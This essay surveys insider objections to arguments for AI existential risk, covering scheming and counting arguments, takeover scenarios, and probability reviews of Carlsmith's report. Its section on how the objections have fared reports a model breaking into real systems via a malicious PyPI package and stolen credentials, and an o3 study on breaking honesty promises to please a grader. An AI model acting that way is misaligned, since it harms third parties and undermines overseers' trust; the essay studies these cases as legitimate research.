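Insiders had been complaining about vague concepts for years. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, told a conference of effective altruists that the published case for AI risk rested on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" and toy examples (*How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, 2018). He later reviewed Carlsmith's report. He described a standard story in which one system suddenly becomes far more capable than everyone else. Its makers then give it a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it takes over the world's resources to pursue it.

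Garfinkel doubted that such a sudden jump was plausible. He also thought the story had the order of events backwards, since machine learning developers usually choose a goal or a source of feedback first, and the system becomes capable during training. He saw no clear reason why human preferences would be especially hard to learn, since machines had already learned to recognize faces and fly helicopters, tasks that nobody can describe in precise rules either.

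Garfinkel developed this point in a 2020 interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He gave the example of a house-cleaning robot, which becomes more capable largely by learning what its owners want from a clean house. If capabilities and goals usually improve together like this, it should be hard to accidentally produce a system that is extremely capable at everything but has very wrong goals.

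These objections weaken the older story more than Grace's outline, which already assumes that systems get their goals from training and allows for a slow loss of control. Garfinkel also anticipated this shift, warning of "justification drift", in which a community stays just as interested in AI while its reasons change. Such drift could be a sign of motivated reasoning, or it could mean that people have fixed an argument after good criticism. One way to tell is to check whether anyone became less worried when an old argument failed.

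Garfinkel had another doubt, which Grace's list doesn't include. Even if AI changes the world enormously, it doesn't follow that people working on it now can steer the outcome. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted the industrial revolution to go well could probably have done little that would still matter today. This objection to spending one's career on AI risk would apply even if the basic case were sound. Garfinkel still thought the work more promising than most alternatives, partly because he estimated that fewer than a hundred people were doing it.

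AI Impacts also sought out optimists. *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* (Bergal, 2020) summarizes conversations with Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and three AI safety researchers, Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and Adam Gleave. All five seemed to expect gradual progress. Shah was optimistic mainly because he thought developers would probably fix problems as they came up. He expected AI systems to fail in smaller ways before any failure could cause extinction, and he expected people to learn from those failures rather than just patch the system and release it again.

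Bergal noticed that many of these arguments had little to do with technical knowledge of AI safety. An economist or a sociologist might be a better judge of whether companies will stop to repair a faulty system. Gleave saw reason to doubt that they would, because he thought AI researchers cared more about flashy results than about reliable systems. Shah and Christiano both said they might change their minds after seeing how the relevant institutions handled real problems.

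### How the objections have fared since

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag, on a fictional target. They were told that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration error.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. To get the flag, the model set out to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it could use to register one. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or similar credential from one of them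 to get into a security company's database.

The PyPI episode counts against the idea that short-term goals are safe. Finding a flag is about as short-term as a goal can be, yet the model went after money, accounts and access because they would help it find the flag. The episode also fits Jenner and Treutlein's prediction that systems with hard objectives will find new and harmful ways to achieve them. It was at least shocking, whereas in one of Grace's hopeful futures AI systems "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained".

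On the other hand, Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond finishing the exercise. The models didn't coordinate with other AI systems or try to hide what they had done. That fits Grace's objection that, for most goals, taking over the world is far too much trouble to be worthwhile. This support is weak because the models may have had no realistic way to take over anything. They were also instructed to attack a computer, so the exercises are a poor guide to how they behave in ordinary use.

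The incidents support her complaint about vagueness more clearly. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic suggested that the models attacked real targets because they believed this. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Whether it made a mistake or was reckless depends on what it believed, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

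The evidence for Shah's optimism is mixed. These failures fell well short of extinction, and developers did learn from them. In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. But Anthropic had no warning from its tests beforehand and never found a definite root cause.

Anthropic found one decision that it regrets. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training that included impossible tasks, where the model was rewarded only if it accepted failure. The other didn't have this training, partly because Anthropic suspected that it made the model lazy. The version without it did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose that one. Grace had expected customers to avoid AI systems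 whose side effects harmed them too much. In this case, employees saw the benefits when they tried the model, but the recklessness showed up only later.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) used an OpenAI model to test more directly whether training gives AI systems the values their developers want. The paper starts from a problem with judging a model by its behavior. During training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. A model that seeks high scores will behave identically to one that follows its developers' intentions whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

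To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

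The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from the same training run. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 16 percentage points in the early version and 78 in the late version. The late version also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. This weighs against Garfinkel's suggestion that capabilities and goals improve together, because as the model got better at working out what was wanted, it increasingly focused on what the grader wanted.

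It also counts against Grace's hope that the gap between human and AI values would be small. A model may match its developers' wishes in every ordinary case and depart from them sharply when the grader rewards something else, which is the kind of error Jenner and Treutlein described. But these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and Grace's hope assumed that developers would train AI systems to have human values. Højmark and colleagues also limit their conclusions to the tasks they tested, which were mostly coding.

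The incidents and the experiment provide little evidence about most of Grace's objections to the third step. They don't measure how much power intelligence brings, how quickly AI could improve itself, or whether AI systems would keep each other in check, and they don't settle the comparison with corporations.

### What the lists share

Insiders most often question the assumption that capabilities will jump suddenly. Garfinkel doubted it, all five of Bergal's interviewees seemed to expect something more gradual, and Grace gave several arguments against it among her nine objections to the third step. But these critics had read and talked to each other. Garfinkel referred his audience to Grace and Christiano for the case against such jumps, Christiano was one of the interviewees, and the interviews came from the project that Grace co-founded. The overlap between their lists is therefore a poor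 guide to how many flaws remain.

None of the lists includes the objection that people can't build AI more capable than humans. Jenner and Treutlein remarked that many skeptics would raise it, but they left it out because Grace hadn't raised it. Progress since 2022 has favored the insiders' view on this point, so an assumption that a whole group shares may still be correct.

The critics also rarely ask whether an AI system has a single set of values. Grace doubted that such systems would pursue their goals consistently, but when she asked how far an AI's values would be from ours, she assumed a single distance. Højmark and colleagues treat the wish to please a grader as something a model might have on coding tasks and lack in conversation. If values vary that much between settings, an AI's values may be close enough to ours in some settings but not in others.

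None of these lists includes an objection to the standard for calling an outcome an existential catastrophe, either, although an outcome could meet it without human extinction. The commenter who raised the soldiers also imagined a future in which people gradually lose control to AI but live slightly better than they did in 2022. Someone who adds up all the happiness that the future could contain will consider this almost as bad as extinction. Many other people would much prefer it to being dead, so for them, showing that humans will lose control isn't enough to show that the future will be about as bad as an empty universe.

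## What do leading alignment researchers' public disagreements expose?

Public arguments between alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, can expose premises that a critic working alone might miss. But an opponent has reason to challenge a premise only if they doubt it. These researchers have argued at length about how likely a catastrophe is, and the premises they left undisputed deserve as much attention as the disputed ones.

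### Yudkowsky and Christiano on the first critical try

In June 2022, Yudkowsky posted "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives more than forty points on why artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, will probably kill everyone. He would have counted a powerful AGI as a success if it was less than roughly certain to kill everybody, even if it didn't have perfect human values, and he thought people were not on course to build even that.

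Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the "first critical try". Researchers can learn from weak systems, but the first time they run one that could kill everyone, a mistake would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Any good behavior they train into weak systems therefore has to carry over to much stronger ones, which have options the weak ones lacked. He is discouraged by the example of natural selection, the only optimization process he knows of that has produced general intelligence. It shaped humans to spread their genes, but once they were clever enough, they invented contraception.

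Paul Christiano, one of the optimists Bergal had interviewed, replied the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which listed nineteen agreements and twenty-seven disagreements. The agreements alone would alarm most readers. He thought AI systems had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, perhaps in an abrupt coup. He expected AI to make the world unrecognizable within years, possibly months, of first having a large impact. He also thought many alignment projects avoid the key difficulties, and that no existing plan was likely to work without a lot of revision.

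Christiano mainly rejected the step from these points to near-certain doom. He said Yudkowsky treated "people must get alignment right on the first critical try" as if it meant "people can't learn anything about alignment from earlier failures". Christiano accepted the first claim but denied the second, because researchers can already build toy versions of alignment failures and experiment on them. He worried more that companies could build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing would force them to solve it in time.

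Christiano also doubted the order of events in Yudkowsky's stories, in which an AI conceals its abilities, then invents nanotechnology and kills everyone at once. He argued that training rewards impressive results, so it should weed out systems that hold back, and people will see slightly less impressive systems first. Those systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly sped up research, including research on alignment. He also thought animal breeding was a better comparison for training than evolution, because developers can shape training deliberately. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have turned out that way.

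In the comments, Yudkowsky took up one point. He had argued in his list that imitating human words probably can't produce a powerful AI safely, because so much thinking happens below the surface. He added that imitation can produce a powerful system, but in the limit this system would be an optimizer that had figured out how to imitate people. Christiano replied that timing matters, because if imitation gives superhuman results before such an optimizer appears, people could use those results. He saw existing language models as evidence that the results would come first, and invited Yudkowsky to make predictions. Another researcher argued on theoretical grounds that the optimizer would come early, but couldn't turn the argument into a concrete milestone, and the discussion moved on to technicalities.

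Christiano's and Yudkowsky's conclusions remained far apart. Christiano later estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future in some way within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned that his numbers changed from day to day. Yudkowsky thought it was too much to expect even a significant chance that anyone would survive.

One commenter had privately written a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky before seeing Christiano's. The commenter found eleven points on both lists and named three more that Christiano had missed. If we treat Christiano's 27 disagreements and the commenter's 14 as two samples, the capture-recapture formula gives 27 × 14 / 11, or about 34 objections in all, of which the two had found 30. The matching is rough, since one point on the commenter's list might correspond to several of Christiano's. And as in El-Emam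 and Laitenberger's simulations, two lists can overlap this much and still miss many flaws that are hard to see.

Yudkowsky asked a commenter, "Why privately?!" He wondered whether people were afraid to disagree with him in public until Christiano did. If they were, published criticism understates the doubt inside the community.

### A bet that surprised both of them

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky claimed the past twenty years had supported his intuitions but made few predictions that anyone could score. The one exception came in 2021, when they compared odds on whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high-school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded the odds in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) as 8% for himself and at least 16% for Yudkowsky.

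Christiano proposed scoring the bet in bits, where one bit doubles the odds in someone's favor. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92/0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Christiano also said that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI capability, from 30% to 50%.

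OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), OpenAI's model worked under the same time limits as human contestants, without tools or the internet. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet.

The bet is a poor test of their main dispute. Christiano had warned that it mostly measured his intuition about a field he had never worked in. They looked for better questions, but many of their disagreements concerned what would happen just before the end of the world. For example, Yudkowsky gave lower odds than Christiano did to the world economy doubling within four years before the end. Christiano was willing to bet on this, but if Yudkowsky won, he could hardly collect until it was almost too late for the winnings to be of use.

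They had also both thought a gold medal was unlikely. One surprise doesn't show that 16% was unreasonable, but a reader who assumed the truth lay between two opposing insiders would have been badly wrong. One commenter thought most people in deep learning would go even higher than 16%, but Christiano guessed that most AI academics would side with him, so it isn't clear that asking outsiders would have helped.

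### Pope, Belrose and counting arguments

Even if evolution is a poor comparison, there may be other reasons to expect training to produce bad goals. One is a counting argument, in which someone concludes that an outcome is likely because most possibilities lead to it. If a bag holds 99 black marbles and one white, someone who draws blindly should expect a black one.

Carlsmith used a counting argument in a later report on scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while planning to gain power. An AI that sincerely wants to be helpful will do well in training, but an AI that wants almost anything else might do equally well, because it knows that behaving badly now would spoil its chances of getting what it wants later. Since far more goals would lead to scheming than to sincere helpfulness, training seems likely to produce a schemer.

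Belrose and Pope (2024), two AI researchers who wrote for a blog called AI Optimists, replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a program has to sort ten pictures into cats and dogs after seeing the right answers for four. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the other six, and only one is completely right. If training picked one of these at random, the program would label all six correctly one time in 64. With a hundred new pictures, it would almost never get them all right.

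Real networks generalize much better than a count of possible functions would suggest. Belrose and Pope describe one that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Nearly every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers on the rest, but the network did well on problems it hadn't seen. Training evidently favors some functions over others, so counting them is little help in predicting which one it will find.

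They blame the principle of indifference, the rule that someone with no reason to favor any possibility should consider them all equally likely. The rule is flawed because the probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. If the two possibilities are "the AI schemes" and "the AI doesn't scheme", the rule gives a 50% chance of scheming.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random line is drawn across the circle. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if you choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if you choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle. The right answer depends on how the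 line was drawn.

Carlsmith conceded that his counting argument wasn't rigorous, but defended it with an analogy. Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing about his tastes, it seems reasonable to guess that he ate Chinese food. Suppose we then learn that Bob also went golfing, although the city has ten times as many movie theaters as golf courses. We would have guessed wrong about his leisure by counting, but that tells us little about his dinner. Similarly, the fact that networks generalize doesn't show that training disfavors schemers. Carlsmith also pointed out that some arguments for scheming depend on the path training takes. For example, a model might pick up a slightly wrong goal early on and later become clever enough to scheme for it.

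Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted the settings of a network's internal numbers. Many different settings can produce the same behavior, and simple behaviors usually correspond to more settings. For example, if a program has 20 bits of memory and a general rule takes up 5, the other 15 are free to vary, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 versions of the program follow the rule. If memorizing the examples takes 12 bits, only 2⁸ = 256 versions do that. Counting versions instead of functions correctly predicts that the program will learn the rule. One of the pair replied that this way of counting makes the argument for scheming much weaker, so they had attacked the stronger version.

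A later commenter under the essay disagreed. Suppose a capable AI has a separate slot in its memory for its goal, and that specifying "be helpful" takes 10 bits. If any other goal would also lead the AI to behave well in training, only one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways of filling the slot gives a helpful AI. But Belrose and Pope deny that such a slot exists. They expect a trained AI to be a collection of habits that people may choose to describe as a goal. They point out that training a whole network for a task usually works better than attaching an interchangeable goal to a general-purpose planner.

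Højmark and colleagues' experiment with OpenAI's o3 bears on this central disagreement. The late version responded sharply to documents about its grader, which is hard to explain if it had learned only fixed habits, though this doesn't show that the model had the same goal in every situation.

Belrose and Pope concluded that the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously was perhaps 0.1% or less, but their main argument doesn't justify such a low number. If counting arguments provide no evidence, the probability of scheming stays where it was before, and Belrose and Pope can't use the principle of indifference to set it low either. The essay briefly offers some direct evidence. For example, small changes in a network's input tend to change its output only slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape.

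The two sides were closer in the 2026 exchange. *Counting arguments in AI safety* argued that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI. A commenter replied that friendly minds would be rare in almost any space of possible minds. The author called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and answered that very few of the possible DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection often produces animals with legs.

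The commenter thought a random superintelligent network would almost never be friendly, but this tiny probability, which came from counting possible networks, hardly affected their final estimates. They gave about a 20% chance that a network built from a model pretrained on data would be friendly, and maybe 50% after further training. They made up these numbers to illustrate their reasoning, and agreed that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training.

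### The critics of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares told Carlsmith that his estimate of the risk was much too low. In 2025, they published a book making their case that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism and takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously, was disappointed by the book. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution, assumed a sudden jump in AI progress, and confused somewhat misaligned AI systems with catastrophically misaligned ones.

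The complaint about a jump may not defeat Yudkowsky's 2022 argument. It required a point after which people can't recover from a mistake, and they could reach that point gradually. But Christiano objected that if progress is gradual, people will have studied systems almost as capable by then. The book also answers the complaint about slight misalignment. Even an AI that kept people around might change them into something it preferred, much as humans turned wolves into dogs. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, people as they are now "would not be its favorite things, among all things it could create". That could be true of an AI that optimizes everything as far as it can, but Grace had questioned whether AI systems would be like that.

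Another sympathetic critic, commenting under Belrose and Pope's essay, attacked the explanation on the book's website for why an AI would want anything other than what its developers trained it to want. The explanation was that "there are many ways to perform well in training". The critic replied with an experiment in which an AI, trained on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge, learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem, even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the new examples.

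A defender answered that, among the goals a network could plausibly learn, the ones we don't want still vastly outnumber the ones we do. The critic asked why this argument wouldn't also rule out speech synthesis, or chatbots that follow instructions in other languages after learning to follow them in English. Neither persuaded the other. The critic still thought that superintelligence might kill everyone for other reasons, and wanted better arguments to convince people not to build it. Someone with that motive will readily reject a bad argument for the conclusion, but has less reason to look for arguments against it.

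Outsiders attacked many of the same things. Barnett and colleagues objected to the analogy with evolution and found no theory that data could refute. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compared the book's reasoning to that of creationists who calculate the odds of a protein assembling itself by chance. Their calculation leaves out natural selection, which keeps small improvements and builds on them. Similarly, developers start from human data and AI systems they have already studied rather than picking a mind at random.

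Belrose and Pope had already found the main flaw in the counting argument for AI risk, but Gyges noticed a further inconsistency. Believers in AI risk accept that possible minds have something in common when they argue that almost any capable mind will seek power, yet they don't look for similar patterns that could help developers find a safe one. Yudkowsky would probably reply that nothing comparable pushes minds toward kindness. That is a claim about how training works, so counting possible minds can't settle it.

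### What both sides leave alone

The table lists the main premises that each side either accepted or didn't challenge in these exchanges.

| Exchange | Premises left alone | What they argued about |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Christiano | AI will far surpass humans; it will transform the world within years of having a large impact; companies can build useful AI without solving alignment | How much people can learn before a mistake is fatal |
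| Belrose and Pope, and Carlsmith | Reasoning about what training favors can tell us how likely scheming is | Whether training favors schemers, and whether AI systems have goals separate from their habits |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, and their sympathetic critics | People could build superintelligence; a badly misaligned one could overpower them | Whether near-certain doom follows |

Other insiders noticed some of these premises. The commenter with the private list disagreed with both Yudkowsky and Christiano about commercial products, arguing that companies might have to solve some alignment problems to make money, since nobody can sell a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. Another commenter thought both men were too gloomy about governments. Some countries responded quite well to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and others very badly, so this commenter thought a good response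 to AI may be possible. Someone replied that AI would be much harder to deal with, partly because a virus can't intelligently fight back.

In these disagreements, almost no one challenged the premise that AI could far surpass humans. This might be a shared blind spot, or the researchers might agree because the evidence is good. The IMO result, which came sooner than either Christiano or Yudkowsky thought likely, is some evidence for the premise, and so is Claude Mythos 5's resourcefulness in the PyPI incident. An outside attack on the premise was also weak. Gyges describes a 2024 paper in which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and coauthors claimed to have proved that a machine can't feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. They argued that even a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges points out that this is another counting argument, and that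 it would seem to rule out phone autocorrect too.

Anthropic's choice of the more usable version of Mythos 5 also lends some support to the premise about commercial products. But that is only one case, and the company did have a commercial reason to make the next models safer.

Progress has given less support to the idea that abstract reasoning can tell us what future AI systems will want. Christiano thought that much of Yudkowsky's reasoning about this was too sloppy to hold up over several steps of inference, but he also expected that people would have to rely on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who rejects how others have used his theorems, thinks the field rests partly on confused ideas. After years of debate over counting arguments, careful people still disagree about whether the chance of scheming is substantial or below one in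 a thousand.

Each of these premises needs its own evidence, even though insiders were right about capabilities. A gold medal in mathematics is evidence that AI can do hard intellectual work. It is much weaker evidence about whether training produces bad goals, and almost no evidence about how governments would respond if it did.

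## What happened when authors of risk reports asked for reviews?

Critics of the case for AI risk often attack different versions of it, which makes their critiques hard to compare. The reviews of Carlsmith's 2021 report are easier to compare because all twelve reviewers read the same text, and most of them put a probability on each of its six premises. These reviews are the closest thing the debate has to a natural experiment on how different critics judge the same argument.

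Carlsmith's report is an imperfect example because his employer, Open Philanthropy, picked the critics. It requested the reviews and collected them by email. All reviewers got the same form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which allowed short answers and asked for rough subjective probabilities. Open Philanthropy planned to show Carlsmith the answers so that he could improve the report, though reviewers could send private remarks separately. The earliest known date on a form is August 10, 2021, when Aschenbrenner (2021) sent in his answers.

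In December 2021, Carlsmith published ten of the reviews, along with some replies, in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He added one by Eli Lifland in 2022 and one by Ben Levinstein in 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in this format.

Soares, Garfinkel, Lifland, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda were all close to the AI safety community. Thorstad and Christian Tarsney were philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute. Levinstein and David Wallace, who is best known for his work on physics, were also philosophers. Two reviewers were anonymous.

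| Reviewer | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Instrumental convergence needs more positive argument, and a permanent loss of power is unlikely |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Catastrophes from misuse and from misaligned AI are connected |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | Developers may find it easy to select AI systems that don't seek power |
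| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | People could correct most failures, and the AI systems' values might be only subtly wrong |
| Wallace | 2% | AI will take longer, and building it may require understanding its goals |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early failures will lead people to prevent large ones |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | People will probably avoid the worst failures, and perhaps they should hand over power anyway |
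| Nanda | 9% | Developers' biases matter as well as their calculations |
| Levinstein | 12% | Well-behaved AI systems may hold others in check, but people may also give power away |
| Lifland | 30% | The report should ask how humanity could reach lasting safety |
| Kokotajlo | 65% | AI will come sooner, and there may be no useful warning |
| Soares | over 77% | Civilization will respond incompetently, and the method makes the risk look too small |

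The median of these estimates is about 3%, which isn't far from Carlsmith's 5%. But the highest is more than three million times the lowest. Carlsmith had also tried low and high values for his premises, which gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and half of the reviewers' estimates fall outside even that range. When he raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he didn't say whether the reviews had influenced him.

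### Where the estimates diverge

The six premises make it possible to see where two people disagree. Carlsmith multiplied his estimates to get

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. The table does the same for Thorstad and for a panel of superforecasters, people with strong records of accurate prediction, who reviewed the report later. Each figure assumes that the premises above it are true.

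| Premise | Carlsmith | Thorstad | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 98% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Their own overall figure | 5% | 0.00002% | 1% |

Thorstad gave advanced AI a higher chance of arriving by 2070 than Carlsmith did, and he agreed that losing power to it would be a catastrophe. Most of their disagreement comes from two premises. Thorstad put the chance that alignment is difficult at one in a thousand and the chance of disempowerment at one in two hundred. If he had accepted Carlsmith's figures for those two premises, his overall estimate would have been 0.7%, higher than Garfinkel's or Aschenbrenner's.

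Thorstad reasonably wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. A missing argument is a reason to doubt a premise, but a probability of 0.1% is close to certainty that the premise is false, and it needs evidence that aligned systems will be easy to build. Claude Mythos 5's search for money and accounts makes the number harder to defend, since Anthropic had found the model attractive enough to choose over a version with better safety scores. The harm in that case was tiny compared with the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so it is weaker evidence about the later steps.

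Wallace's total was 2% largely because he gave only a 10% chance that the relevant AI systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. AI has progressed so quickly since then that this figure now looks much too low. If we set this first premise to 100% and leave his other numbers alone, his total rises to about 17%, compared with 14% for Nanda and 8% for Carlsmith. Wallace gave no figure for the final premise, so this calculation treats it as certain. Garfinkel's total rises only to 1.4%, because he was also optimistic about alignment.

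Wallace might have changed his other numbers too. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI system's motivations before they could build one that capable. If capable systems arrive first, he has one less reason for optimism. A reader who saw only the totals would have counted Wallace among those unconvinced by the argument, though much of his doubt was about the date.

### Does multiplying premises make the risk look too small?

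Soares agreed that the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% and praised the report as clear and well-reasoned. But he worried in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the report's method had produced its estimate. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%, so an argument with n premises ends up near 1/2ⁿ, whatever it is about. That is 12.5% for three premises and about 1.6% for six, and Carlsmith's estimate lies between them.

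Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* had described this error. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that Trump would probably fail. Yudkowsky thought that Silver had judged the later stages using his existing view of Trump, when he should have imagined what he would believe after watching Trump win all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky added that even people who know this find it hard to change their minds enough in response to something they are only imagining.

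An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to go wrong. The world is equally likely to be careless or careful. In a careless world each thing goes wrong with probability 0.9, and in a careful one with probability 0.1. Anyone who considers the three separately will give each a probability of 0.5 and multiply to get 0.125. But if the first thing has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, so the second now has a probability of 0.82. If that goes wrong too, the third has a probability of 0.89. The correct answer is

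0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89 ≈ 0.365

which is nearly three times as high. The multiplication was right both times. The mistake was to use the wrong probabilities for the later steps.

Carlsmith had anticipated some of this in the report, where he said that people may treat the premises as less connected than they are, and that catastrophe could happen even if one of them were false. But he replied to Soares that some claims do require several things to be true. Someone who predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning during a shark attack should multiply the probabilities. Putting everything into one premise can hide how much has to happen. Carlsmith thought the case for AI risk needed at least three separate claims: that the AI will arrive, that alignment will be a real problem, and that people will fail to solve it and die. He also doubted that his uncertainties were closely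 connected. The difficulty of alignment, for example, doesn't seem to depend much on when AI arrives.

Carlsmith and Soares each tried the argument with a different number of steps. Carlsmith's three-premise version used 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, close to his original 5%. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% when he quickly filled in all six, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the mistake himself. But eight points is a small part of the difference between 5% and 77%, so the number of steps can't be the main reason they disagree. Carlsmith's test is weaker evidence because, as he admitted, he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Some of his reviewers may have been more affected by the number of steps. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

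Soares also objected that Carlsmith required several things to go wrong for humanity to lose, but only one thing to go right for it to survive. Someone could just as easily require several things to go right, such as humanity having at least twenty years to prepare, an easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares made up for illustration, humanity would have only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed out that humanity might not need all three to survive. For instance, a competent research community might solve the problem in fifteen years.

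Lifland made a related complaint. He compared the situation to a strategy board game, where good players think about how to reach a winning position as well as how to avoid losing on the next turn. He argued that humanity would have to reach a state in which nobody builds an AI that takes over, which is harder than making one AI safe. Carlsmith agreed that such a state was important but thought that the idea of "winning" would bring in too many other issues, such as the misuse of AI systems that do what their owners want.

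*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes how a pessimist can produce a high probability by listing many alternative routes to an outcome. This is the reverse of the error in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, where a skeptic produces a low probability by adding steps that must all happen. If someone names ten routes to disaster that can't happen together and gives each 5%, the total is 50%. If each should have been 1%, the total should have been 10%.

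The exchange left the biggest disagreement unresolved. One commenter thought much of the dispute about AI risk depended on whether training tends to produce bad goals even when developers try to prevent it. The commenter had hoped Soares would give a decisive argument, but said the two men seemed happy to disagree. Soares wrote that he wasn't sure where they really disagreed. An outsider who needed convincing might have insisted on an answer.

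### The panel of 21 superforecasters

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, started a project to have superforecasters review the report. When the exchange collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the project and paid the forecasting company Good Judgment under a $231,000 contract. The 21 reviewers had less reason than most insiders to care what the answer was, but their funder also employed Carlsmith.

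The forecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added judgments, and everyone could update their forecasts in May 2023. The final medians were higher than Carlsmith's estimates for each of the first three premises, which were that people would build such systems, have strong reasons to use them and find them hard to align. Multiplying the probabilities for these three premises gives about 42% for the panel and 21% for Carlsmith.

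Carlsmith and the panel disagree about what would follow if the first three premises were true. Carlsmith's figures for the remaining premises imply a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the panel's imply 0.5%. They differ most on the fifth premise, that unintended power-seeking which has caused a trillion dollars of damage will go on to disempower nearly everyone. Carlsmith gave this a 40% chance, the panel gave it 5%, and Soares gave it 95% in his quick six-premise estimate.

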